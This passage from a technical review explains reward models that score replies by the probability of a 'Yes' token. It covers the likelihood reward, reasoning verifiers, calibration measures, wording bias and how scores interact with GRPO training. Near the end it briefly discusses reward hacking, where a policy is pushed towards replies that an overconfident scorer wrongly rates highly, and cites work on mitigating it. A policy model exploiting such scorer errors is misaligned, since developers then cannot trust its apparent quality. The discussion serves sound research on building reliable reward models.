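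Rewording hurt the likelihood reward more clearly in a small controlled experiment. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred replies expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes". At test time, Razin and colleagues paraphrased both the preferred replies, using wording such as "My response would be certainly", and the rejected ones.

The scalar head and P(Yes) ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The likelihood reward ranked only about 2% of them correctly, although it had ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the likelihood reward score almost every reworded disagreement higher than the reworded agreement.

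Training that raises the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words in the same position, including "certainly", even though the two mean much the same here. A scalar head doesn't have this problem because its score depends on the hidden state after the whole reply, and replies with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states. The P(Yes) scorer benefits in the same way, because its answer token is always "Yes", whatever words the reply contains.

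Some researchers had suggested instead that the likelihood reward does badly because the model must learn to write good replies to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The likelihood reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a scalar head, although the same model wrote no correct routes.

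The likelihood reward clearly did better than both of the other designs in one case, ranking maths and code after training on chat. Its weakness with new wording therefore doesn't mean that it generalises worse in every respect. Razin and colleagues leave open why it did better on maths and code.

### Two comparisons from 2026

The RMGAP results described earlier show that a token logit can rank replies better than chance without any reward training. However, Zhou and Li compared the logit with a written grade from the same model, not with a Bradley-Terry model.

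Comparing the ordinal reward model from the previous section with the same model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is a more controlled test of the training loss. The ordinal model has a small lead, about the same as the "helpfulness" scorer's lead in the NVIDIA tests and well below that of the scorer trained on many criteria.

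## What changes when the model reasons before the answer token?

A one-token scorer must detect any mistake in a reply during a single forward pass. A reasoning scorer first writes a critique, often a step-by-step check of the reply, and then answers the yes-or-no question. The developer still reads the probability of "Yes", but the critique is now part of the preceding text, so the model can use intermediate results it has written down, such as a recalculated total.

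The model samples the critique at random, so a second run can produce a different critique and a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample $K$ critiques for each reply and average the results:

$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid x,\,y,\,v_k,\,q)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $v_k$ the $k$-th critique and $q$ the yes-or-no question. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

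In one example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find what percentage of the total time she spent editing. The reply gets the total right (7.5 hours) but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The correct answer is 1.5 divided by 7.5, or 20%. Suppose that two critiques point out that 90 is in minutes, and the probabilities of "Yes" after them are 0.02 and 0.04. A third critique misses the error, and the probability after it is 0.97. The average is 0.34, low enough to rank the reply below most correct ones. A developer who used only one of these critiques, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the 0.97.

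A single bad critique can move an average of three probabilities by at most a third. An average of log-odds has no such limit, so one very confident "Yes" can outweigh the other critiques, just as it can outweigh other criteria when log-odds are averaged across them.

### Training on synthetic critiques

Training a reasoning verifier requires critiques as well as labels. For the two word tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that produced correct critiques. For GSM8K, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them. Keeping only the critiques whose verdict matches the label still lets many poor ones through, because a model that guesses gets half the verdicts right. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which makes errors easier to find. The verifier never sees this reference. Showing Gemini the reference improved the trained verifier, and so did training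 on several critiques of each solution.

The main results use best-of-N and average the score over 32 critiques of each solution. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school maths. On the word tasks, where the test lists were longer than any in training, it rose from 5% to 45.3%.

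The lower figure in each case is the success rate of a single attempt with no verifier. These gains therefore combine the benefit of sampling many solutions, the benefit of having any trained verifier, and the benefit of reasoning. To isolate the last of these, one needs the result for a classifier that picks from the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues give all three figures for four maths subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams:

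| Subject | Single attempt | Best-of-N, classifier | Best-of-N, reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The classifier alone accounts for most of the gain in every row. Reasoning adds 0.5 to 3.5 points, and it adds more in the harder subjects.

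On MATH, the reasoning verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with only 5 solutions. This saves computation only if solutions take much more computation to generate than critiques. At 32 critiques per solution, the verifier writes 160 critiques, while the classifier needs 32 forward passes and generates no text. Fewer critiques may be enough, however. On GSM8K, averaging over two critiques beat using a single critique made from the most likely token at each step, and on college mathematics even one critique did better than the classifier.

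### Better on correctness, worse on other criteria

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built a reasoning version of their yes-or-no scorer without collecting any critiques. They trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning to read a conversation and a criterion, reason in writing, and answer "Yes" or "No". They again use the log-odds as the score, measured after the reasoning.

| Test | One-token scorer | Reasoning scorer |
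|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| PrincipleBench, overall | 91.6 | 83.8 |
| PrincipleBench, relevance | 94.9 | 79.7 |
| PrincipleBench, avoiding repetition | 100 | 82.1 |
| PrincipleBench, accuracy | 89.4 | 84.0 |

The reasoning scorer improved most over the one-token scorer on tasks where checking a reply requires working something out, but it did worse on chat and on nearly every criterion in PrincipleBench. Because it writes so much text before answering, the reasoning scorer took more than 10 seconds per item, while the one-token scorer took less than 0.1.

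The NVIDIA team suggest that the losses come from the starting model. Developers usually build reasoning scorers from models already trained for maths, coding and logic, where only correctness counts, so the critiques may focus on correctness even when the scorer is asked about repetition. Consistent with this, the other four reasoning models they tested all scored lower on PrincipleBench than every single-pass model. But if the critiques focus on correctness, the reasoning scorer should have kept its score on the accuracy criterion, and it lost 5.4 points there. The two scorers also have different base models (the one-token version uses Llama-3.3-70B), so some of the gains and losses may not come from reasoning.

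### Why the probability moves towards 0 or 1

If a critique ends by stating that step 3 is wrong, the answer token mostly repeats that verdict. Training strengthens this tendency. A one-token scorer learns intermediate probabilities for doubtful replies because it can't determine the label from the text alone. When every training critique states a verdict that matches the label, the model can predict the label from the critique, so the loss is lowest at a probability of 0 or 1.

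The model's uncertainty then shows up in which critique it happens to write. Averaged over all possible critiques, the probability of "Yes" is

$$P(\text{Yes})=\sum_v P(v)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid v)$$

If $P(\text{Yes}\mid v)$ is always close to 0 or 1, this sum is approximately the share of critiques that end in "Yes". Zhang and colleagues report two scores that closely fit this pattern. The reply about Carol's song averaged 0.2498, close to 8 out of 32 (0.25), and a wrong solution to a competition problem scored 0.438, close to 14 out of 32 (0.4375). If that reading is right, 14 of the 32 critiques of the wrong solution ended in "Yes", and a developer who sampled only one critique would have had a 44% chance of getting a "Yes".

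Most of the gradation in the score must then come from averaging over critiques, which takes a lot of compute. If a share $q$ of critiques end in "Yes", an average over $K$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. For $q=0.44$, this is 0.25 with 4 critiques and still 0.09 with 32.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and label prompts as safe or unsafe. After reasoning, the models gave most of their answers a probability near 1, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the researchers swapped in reasoning that led to a different answer, the prediction flipped and its probability stayed near 1. They conclude that the answer token extracts a decision from the reasoning and carries no information about confidence.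 Models fine-tuned to answer without reasoning produced a much wider range of probabilities, but were about 3% less accurate on average than models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first.

Two replies can still get different log-odds scores after this collapse. For example, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 2.3 apart in log-odds. Such gaps are a doubtful measure of quality, since they could just as well reflect how plainly each critique stated its verdict. *VERDI* (2026), which estimates how far to trust a judge's verdict, reports that the token probability can stay near 1 even when the reasoning contradicts the conclusion.

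*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge that chooses among four verdicts, one of which is "conflicting". The token probabilities were meant to show whether the judge had seriously considered that verdict, but the judge wrote its reasoning first, so a low probability for "conflicting" didn't rule that out. In another version, the judge had to answer with a single letter. The three letters it didn't choose had log-probabilities between −24 and −30 (probabilities below one in ten billion), and the most likely alternatives were punctuation marks and word fragments. Probabilities can therefore be extreme even without a long critique.

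This also increases the risk in the NVIDIA team's rule of scoring a reply −50 when either "Yes" or "No" is missing from the top 20 tokens. After a clearly favourable critique, punctuation and other spellings of "Yes" could push "No" out of the top 20, and the reply would score −50 despite the critique.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, for judges that give grades, the mean of the probabilities over all grades did better than the single most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. Asking for reasoning first narrowed the distribution. For GPT-4o grading one reply at a time, the measure of spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039. When the mean was used as the score, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. These results are compatible with the gains on maths, where the verifier had trained on critiques and averaged over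 32 of them. But they suggest that a developer who prompts an existing model and can run it only once per reply may do better to skip the critique.

Other methods can also recover some gradation. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes calibrating with the whole pattern of repeated verdicts, because a majority vote treats a 17–15 split the same as a unanimous result. *VERDI* examines a single critique instead of sampling repeatedly. It checks whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict, how the evidence balances, and whether the quotations in the critique are real, then combines these signals with logistic regression.

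### Learning to critique from preference pairs

The verifiers above learn from labels on single replies, whereas *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a pointwise reasoning scorer from preference pairs. The model reads one reply, writes a critique and then writes a numeric score, so the score is part of the text rather than a token's logit.

For each pair, the model writes four critiques with scores for the chosen reply and four for the rejected one. A critique of the chosen reply gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected reply's average, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected reply gets 1 if its score is below the chosen reply's average. Suppose the chosen reply's scores are 8, 7, 8 and 6, and the rejected reply's are 5, 7, 6 and 6. The averages are 7.25 and 6. The chosen reply's last score isn't above 6, so that critique gets −1 and becomes less likely, while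 the other three become more likely. All four critiques of the rejected reply get 1. The algorithm compares each reward only with the others for the same reply, so these four equal rewards cause no change. If annotators strongly preferred the chosen reply, its scores must be a full point above the rejected reply's average, and the rejected reply's scores must be a full point below the chosen reply's average.

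Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves all these rewards unchanged, so the method, like Bradley-Terry training, doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward. The model kept widening the gaps between scores, even for replies already in the right order, until training collapsed.

With Qwen3-32B and about 21,000 pairs, the method scored 79.6 on RM-Bench and 74.6 on JudgeBench, compared with 74.3 and 68.9 for a Bradley-Terry model with the same base and data. A pairwise judge scored 84.3 and 71.1. Reasoning explains some of the lead over Bradley-Terry, because Qwen3-32B scored 76.8 and 68.9 before any reward training, when it was prompted to think and grade.

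A test with Qwen3-8B better isolates the effect of the critique. Training the model to write only a score lowered its accuracy from 77.9 to 76.8 on RM-Bench and from 70.0 to 66.4 on JudgeBench. The written score seems to follow closely from the critique. When GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques without their scores and guessed the scores, its guesses correlated at 0.89 with the originals.

Averaging over samples helped here too. For the 32-billion-parameter model, mean accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one sample to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Ties fell from 8.2% of pairs to 2.3% and then 0.47%. If a tie counts as an error, deciding 7.7% of pairs by coin toss instead of leaving them tied would add almost 4 points, so finer scores could explain nearly all of the 4.2-point improvement.

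The main argument for pointwise scoring is that it takes less compute during policy training. When the policy writes eight replies to a prompt, a pointwise scorer makes eight evaluations. One pairwise method that Song and colleagues tested compares each reply with four others, which takes 32 comparisons. Their pointwise scorer spent 210 seconds per training step on judging, compared with 560 for another pairwise judge. It took 22 hours longer to train than that judge but saved 61 hours of policy training. A Bradley-Terry model, which generates no text, was faster than both.

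### Reward models for images

There is little evidence on reasoning about images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* includes results for UnifiedReward-Think, an extension of UnifiedReward that reasons at length before judging. When prompted to rate one image at a time, UnifiedReward-Think agreed with human preferences in 53.6% of pairs, barely better than chance, compared with 60.0% for UnifiedReward. It also scored lower on tests of counting, position and composition (69.6% versus 77.2%) and ran much more slowly. However, its developers had trained it only to compare two images, so these results are weak evidence about how a model trained to critique single images would perform.

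The same paper tested a one-token scorer trained on P(Yes). The scorer kept most of the base model's visual understanding but predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately than a scalar head. The training loss may explain part of this gap. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the model can't predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. Using the log-odds score in the same loss would remove that limit.

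## Can the score be read as a probability, and how much does the wording matter?

A score of 0.9 from a token-logit reward model can be read as a 90% chance that the reply is good only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the replies it scores near 0.9 are good. A model can rank replies well without being calibrated, and rewording the question can change the score of the same reply.

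### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a researcher sorts scored replies into bins of similar scores, then compares each bin's mean score with the share of its replies that are good. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of replies in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share good}_b-\text{mean score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of replies in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model scores ten replies as follows:

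| Scores in the bin | Good replies | Mean score | Share good | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.30. It depends on the choice of bins. With all ten replies in a single bin, the mean score is 0.60 and the share of good replies is 0.50, so the ECE falls to 0.10 because overconfidence at the top offsets underconfidence in the middle. Papers choose their bins differently, which makes it risky to compare their figures. (Ten replies are also far too few for a real measurement.)

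Ranking is separate from calibration. Suppose the two bad replies in the top bin are the ones that scored 0.94 and 0.90. The five good and five bad replies form 25 pairs, and the good reply has the higher score in 20 of them. This share, 0.80, is the AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. Dividing every score by 10 leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, as any increasing transformation would. But the mean score falls to 0.06 and the ECE rises to 0.44. A model that gives all ten replies a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but can't rank them.

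The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, so lower is better. The original scores get 0.224 and the constant 0.5 gets 0.25, so the original scores do slightly better on this measure despite their much worse ECE.

Some uses don't need calibration. *Auditing the Judge* points out that if a company can check only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, any increasing transformation of the score selects the same answers. The AUROC can still mislead here, because it gives equal weight to all possible review budgets. In one test on GSM8K, the judge's YES/NO probability and a small classifier that read the judge's internal activations had AUROCs that didn't clearly differ, but at a 5% budget the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

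A rule such as "release every answer that scores above 0.9" does need calibration, at least near the cutoff. (Bradley-Terry scores can't support such a rule directly, because their zero is arbitrary.)

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is an early and influential study of these probabilities in pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) was the probability the model assigned to option A.

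They first tested this on multiple-choice questions, pairing each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Accuracy and calibration improved with model size.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K and writing Python functions. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated, usually lying close to 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples made calibration reasonable but improved AUROC less.

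The difficulty likely arises partly because a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Even so, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one improved the judgement further, considerably on short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and code. For a question about the third US president, the prompt listed five attempts, including Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and then asked whether Monroe was correct. But the score is no longer pointwise, because it also depends on the other answers in the prompt.

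Calibration failed in several other settings. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was badly miscalibrated, although dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

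Calibration also suffered on new subjects. Kadavath and colleagues trained a scalar head to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, the head ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data improved these figures to 0.987 and 0.042. On a story-completion task, the trivia-only version gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

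### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers usually build a scorer from a model that has had post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training affects P(True) in six open-weight models. They asked separately about each of the four options in MMLU questions. In the table, "chat template" means the turn markers described earlier.

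| Model | ECE, pretrained only | ECE, instruction-tuned, no chat template | ECE, instruction-tuned, chat template | Brier, pretrained only | Brier, instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
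| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

The average expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with instruction tuning and to 0.29 with the chat template. The template made calibration worse for three models and better for the other three.

Only one option in four is true, so a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. The pretrained Gemma 3 4B has almost exactly that Brier score, so its low ECE doesn't mean that it could tell right options from wrong ones. After tuning, its ECE is 0.655, close to the 0.75 it would get by answering "true" with certainty every time.

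The evidence of harm is clearer for Llama 3.1 70B because its pretrained version was both calibrated and informative, with a Brier score of 0.099. The tuned model scored 0.183 with the chat template and 0.103 without it, so nearly all of the increase came with the template.

P(True) also depended on whose message contained the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as the model's own earlier message than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The increase ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B. The input to the 2022 models did not indicate who had written the text, but chat markers do. A developer who scores a reply in its original place in the conversation may therefore get higher scores than one who pastes it into a user's message.

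*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to incentives. Developers optimise what they measure, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered maths questions immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on another set of maths problems.

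These studies tested general-purpose models. Training a model as a scorer with cross-entropy loss may restore some calibration, because that loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate. Yaldiz and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which uses this loss, gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, even on data unlike the training set. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces, and they found none with well-calibrated answer probabilities when they drew 64 outputs per question from the starting models.

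At worst, a judge's token probabilities tend to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. *VERDI* found this in judges built on Qwen3.5 models, where using token probability to distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones gave an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49 (chance is 0.5). An increasing transformation of the probabilities can't fix this because it preserves their order.

### How the wording moves the score

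Suppose a template makes a model lean towards "Yes" more than the quality of the replies justifies. The table shows how a constant lean and a varying lean would change the log-odds scores of three replies, with the two-way probabilities in brackets. The constant lean adds 1.5 to every score. The varying lean adds 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B and 3.0 to C, perhaps because C is long and confident.

| Reply | No lean | Constant lean | Varying lean |
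|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 (0.88) | 3.5 (0.97) | 2.5 (0.92) |
| B | 0.5 (0.62) | 2.0 (0.88) | 0.7 (0.67) |
| C | −1.0 (0.27) | 0.5 (0.62) | 2.0 (0.88) |

The constant lean preserves the order of the scores and the gaps between them, so best-of-N picks the same reply. It also cancels in policy-training methods that compare replies to the same prompt. But it makes a cutoff at zero accept C, a reply that is probably bad. The varying lean also makes the cutoff unreliable, and it puts C above B.

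A general tendency to agree, like that of the tuned Gemma 3 4B, is closest to the constant case, though it probably varies somewhat between replies. The order of the options can add another bias. In the format that Kadavath and colleagues used, "True" is always option A, so a preference for the letter A raises P(True) regardless of the answer. A developer can remove this bias by asking twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and averaging the scores. If the preference shifts the log-odds by 0.6, the two scores are $s+0.6$ and $s-0.6$, which average to $s$.

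The names of the options also matter. The model's avoidance of "none of the above" is one example. monoT5's results with "apple" and "orange" suggest that training on enough labeled examples can remove most of this effect. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models were better calibrated when they answered with an option's letter than when they wrote out the whole answer.

Changing the criterion changes which property the score measures, so it can reorder replies as well as bias their scores. The new order may be justified, since an accurate reply can be unclear, but it may also be less accurate, as in the NVIDIA test where a single fixed criterion lowered accuracy on JudgeBench.

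An irrelevant criterion, such as the sexual harassment rule applied to advice about a fire, is even more troublesome. Neither "Yes" nor "No" follows naturally from the text, so small details of phrasing can decide the score. Suppose reply A beats reply B by 0.4 in log-odds on each of four relevant criteria but happens to score 2.0 lower on a fifth, irrelevant criterion. The total difference is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, so B ranks higher.

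Li and colleagues select the rules on which two replies differ most, which increases this risk because an irrelevant rule with erratic scores can produce a large difference by chance. Their bonus for relevance, which they compute from the similarity between numerical representations of the rule and the prompt, should reduce it. They compare applying random rules to judging a cybercrime case by traffic law, but they don't measure how erratic the scores become.

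*Reward Auditor* measures how sensitive scores are to changes in the text, such as typos, irrelevant details or a different format. It computes the sigmoid of the score difference between the two replies in each pair, once before the change and once after. It then tests whether this confidence in the better reply has fallen systematically, and divides the average fall by its standard deviation to measure the size of the effect. A developer could apply the same test to a reworded question. Because a constant added to both replies' scores doesn't affect their difference, the test detects only changes that could alter rankings.

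### Repairing the scores

The most general repair is to fit a scale and an offset on replies with known labels:

$$p=\sigma(a\,s+b)$$

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls this Platt scaling and notes that temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy on labelled replies that the model didn't train on.

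Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 turns a log-odds score of 4 into 1.6 and lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.83. This scaling corrects scores that are too extreme, but it can't remove a lean. Under the constant lean, the scores of 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, so C still passes a cutoff at zero. Adding an offset of −1.5 to the unscaled scores restores all three original scores. Under the varying lean, no positive scale and offset can put B back above C.

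The 2022 result used a temperature of 2.5, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a temperature of 1.75 brought its judge close to perfect calibration. That judge is a BERT classifier, so the result doesn't show how well temperature scaling would work on the logit of "Yes". A temperature fitted on one kind of prompt may also fail on another, as the predictor trained on trivia did on stories.

Changing only the prompt can improve calibration. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving the answer from the model's message to the user's reduced the ECE of P(True) by an average of 9.8 percentage points. In the 2022 study, adding worked examples also improved calibration but made the prompt longer.

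Another idea is to run the template with an empty reply and subtract its log-odds score from every other score. If the empty input scores 1.5 only because of the wording, subtraction removes this constant lean without any labels. But an empty reply to a maths problem is a bad answer, and if it scores −2 for that reason, subtracting −2 raises every score by 2 and creates a lean. The method makes more sense for questions such as whether a text is positive, where an empty text favours neither answer. With one fixed empty input, the correction is the same for all replies and can't change their order.

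Averaging scores over paraphrased questions can reduce a lean that varies with the wording. If each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the error in the average over four wordings has a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging would not remove a preference for long replies that appears under every wording. Including a reversed question, such as "Is the answer incorrect?", helps correct for a lean towards "Yes". If that lean is $d$ on both questions, the log-odds scores are $s+d$ and $-s+d$, and half their difference is $s$. The arguments for paraphrasing and for subtracting the score of an empty input are arithmetical, and none of the studies above tested either method on a token-logit reward model.

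A developer who only needs a reliable cutoff can set one without first turning the scores into probabilities. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a limit on a judge's uncertainty, so that with high confidence its error rate stays below a level the user chooses. If the uncertainty exceeds this limit, the judge searches the web for evidence, and if the uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

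## What happens when a policy is trained on the score?

A cutoff depends on the level of the score, whereas reinforcement learning often depends only on the differences between scores. This is clearest in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used with their yes-or-no scorers. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

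$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of reply $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026).

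### Which changes to the score cancel

In GRPO, adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, because the mean shifts by the same amount. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry model's scores for each prompt therefore has no effect. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation is multiplied by the same constant.

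A constant lean towards "Yes" shifts every reply's log-odds by the same amount but changes their probabilities by different amounts. In the earlier example, three replies had log-odds of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 before the lean added 1.5 to each. If the reward is the log-odds, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 with or without the lean. If the reward is P(Yes), the lean raises the middle reply's advantage from 0.13 to 0.38.

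Switching from P(Yes) to log-odds changes the spacing between scores, and GRPO doesn't cancel that. Suppose a policy writes four replies that all score well:

| P(Yes) | Log-odds | Advantage from P(Yes) | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −1.53 | −1.09 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.52 |

Training on P(Yes) pushes the policy most strongly away from the worst reply, while training on log-odds pushes it most strongly towards the best one and gives little credit to the reply with a P(Yes) of 0.99. If the developer instead sampled a verdict for each reply and scored "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, there would be about an 85% chance that all four replies got a "Yes". Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

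(The table divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which shrinks all the advantages here by 13%. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the advantage, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards.)

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Four replies with P(Yes) of 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as if they differed widely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the scale of the reward matters again. In the table's example, the advantages would run from −0.06 to 0.04 with P(Yes), and from −1.96 to 2.75 with log-odds. One drawback, according to Lambert, is that questions the policy nearly always gets wrong count for less, although their few correct answers may be valuable to learn from.

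### Should extreme scores count for more?

Wang and colleagues chose log-odds partly because they wanted confident scores to have more influence. They checked this with a simulation, without a language model. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 16 values of P(Yes) between 0 and 1, computed the GRPO advantages, and divided the size of each advantage by the average size in its group. This ratio is the reply's weight, so a reply with a weight of 2 has twice the average influence on the update.

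| P(Yes) | Weight with log-odds | Weight with P(Yes) | Weight with a sampled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3.38 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.99 | 3.34 | 1.86 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues also argue that using log-odds as the reward adapts training to how well the policy is doing. If five replies have P(Yes) of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the middle one has an advantage of 0 with P(Yes) but −0.24 with log-odds, because the best reply pulls up the mean. Training therefore concentrates on the very best replies when most are good. When most are bad, with P(Yes) from 0.01 to 0.05, the middle reply has an advantage of +0.24, and training mainly pushes the policy away from the worst replies and towards more varied ones. They say only that they believe this may help.

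The simulation shows how much each reply influences the policy. Whether that influence improves the policy depends on whether the extreme scores are right. In the four-reply example, if the scorer wrongly gives a bad reply a P(Yes) of 0.999, using log-odds as the reward pushes the policy towards that reply about 50% harder than using P(Yes) does. Reasoning scorers are a particular worry because their probabilities tend to move close to 0 or 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong.

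The −50 rule for missing answer tokens could also distort the advantages within a group. If four replies score 4, 3, 2 and 1, their advantages are evenly spaced from 1.34 to −1.34. If the last reply scores −50 instead, the other three have advantages of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.53, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is best.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues for the opposite choice, a reward with an upper limit. It subtracts the score of a reference reply from the score of the policy's reply and applies the sigmoid function, so the reward changes fastest when the two scores are about equal and flattens out as the policy's score rises above the reference. The final version averages the result over several reference replies. A developer could do the same with log-odds scores. With a single reference reply at 3.0, the four replies in the first table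 would get advantages of −1.28, −0.62, 0.67 and 1.23. The lowest and highest of these fall between the corresponding values in the two columns. The two-way probability is the special case in which the reference score is 0. It works less well once every reply scores far above 0, because all the replies are then on the flat part of the curve.

### Policies trained on yes-or-no scores

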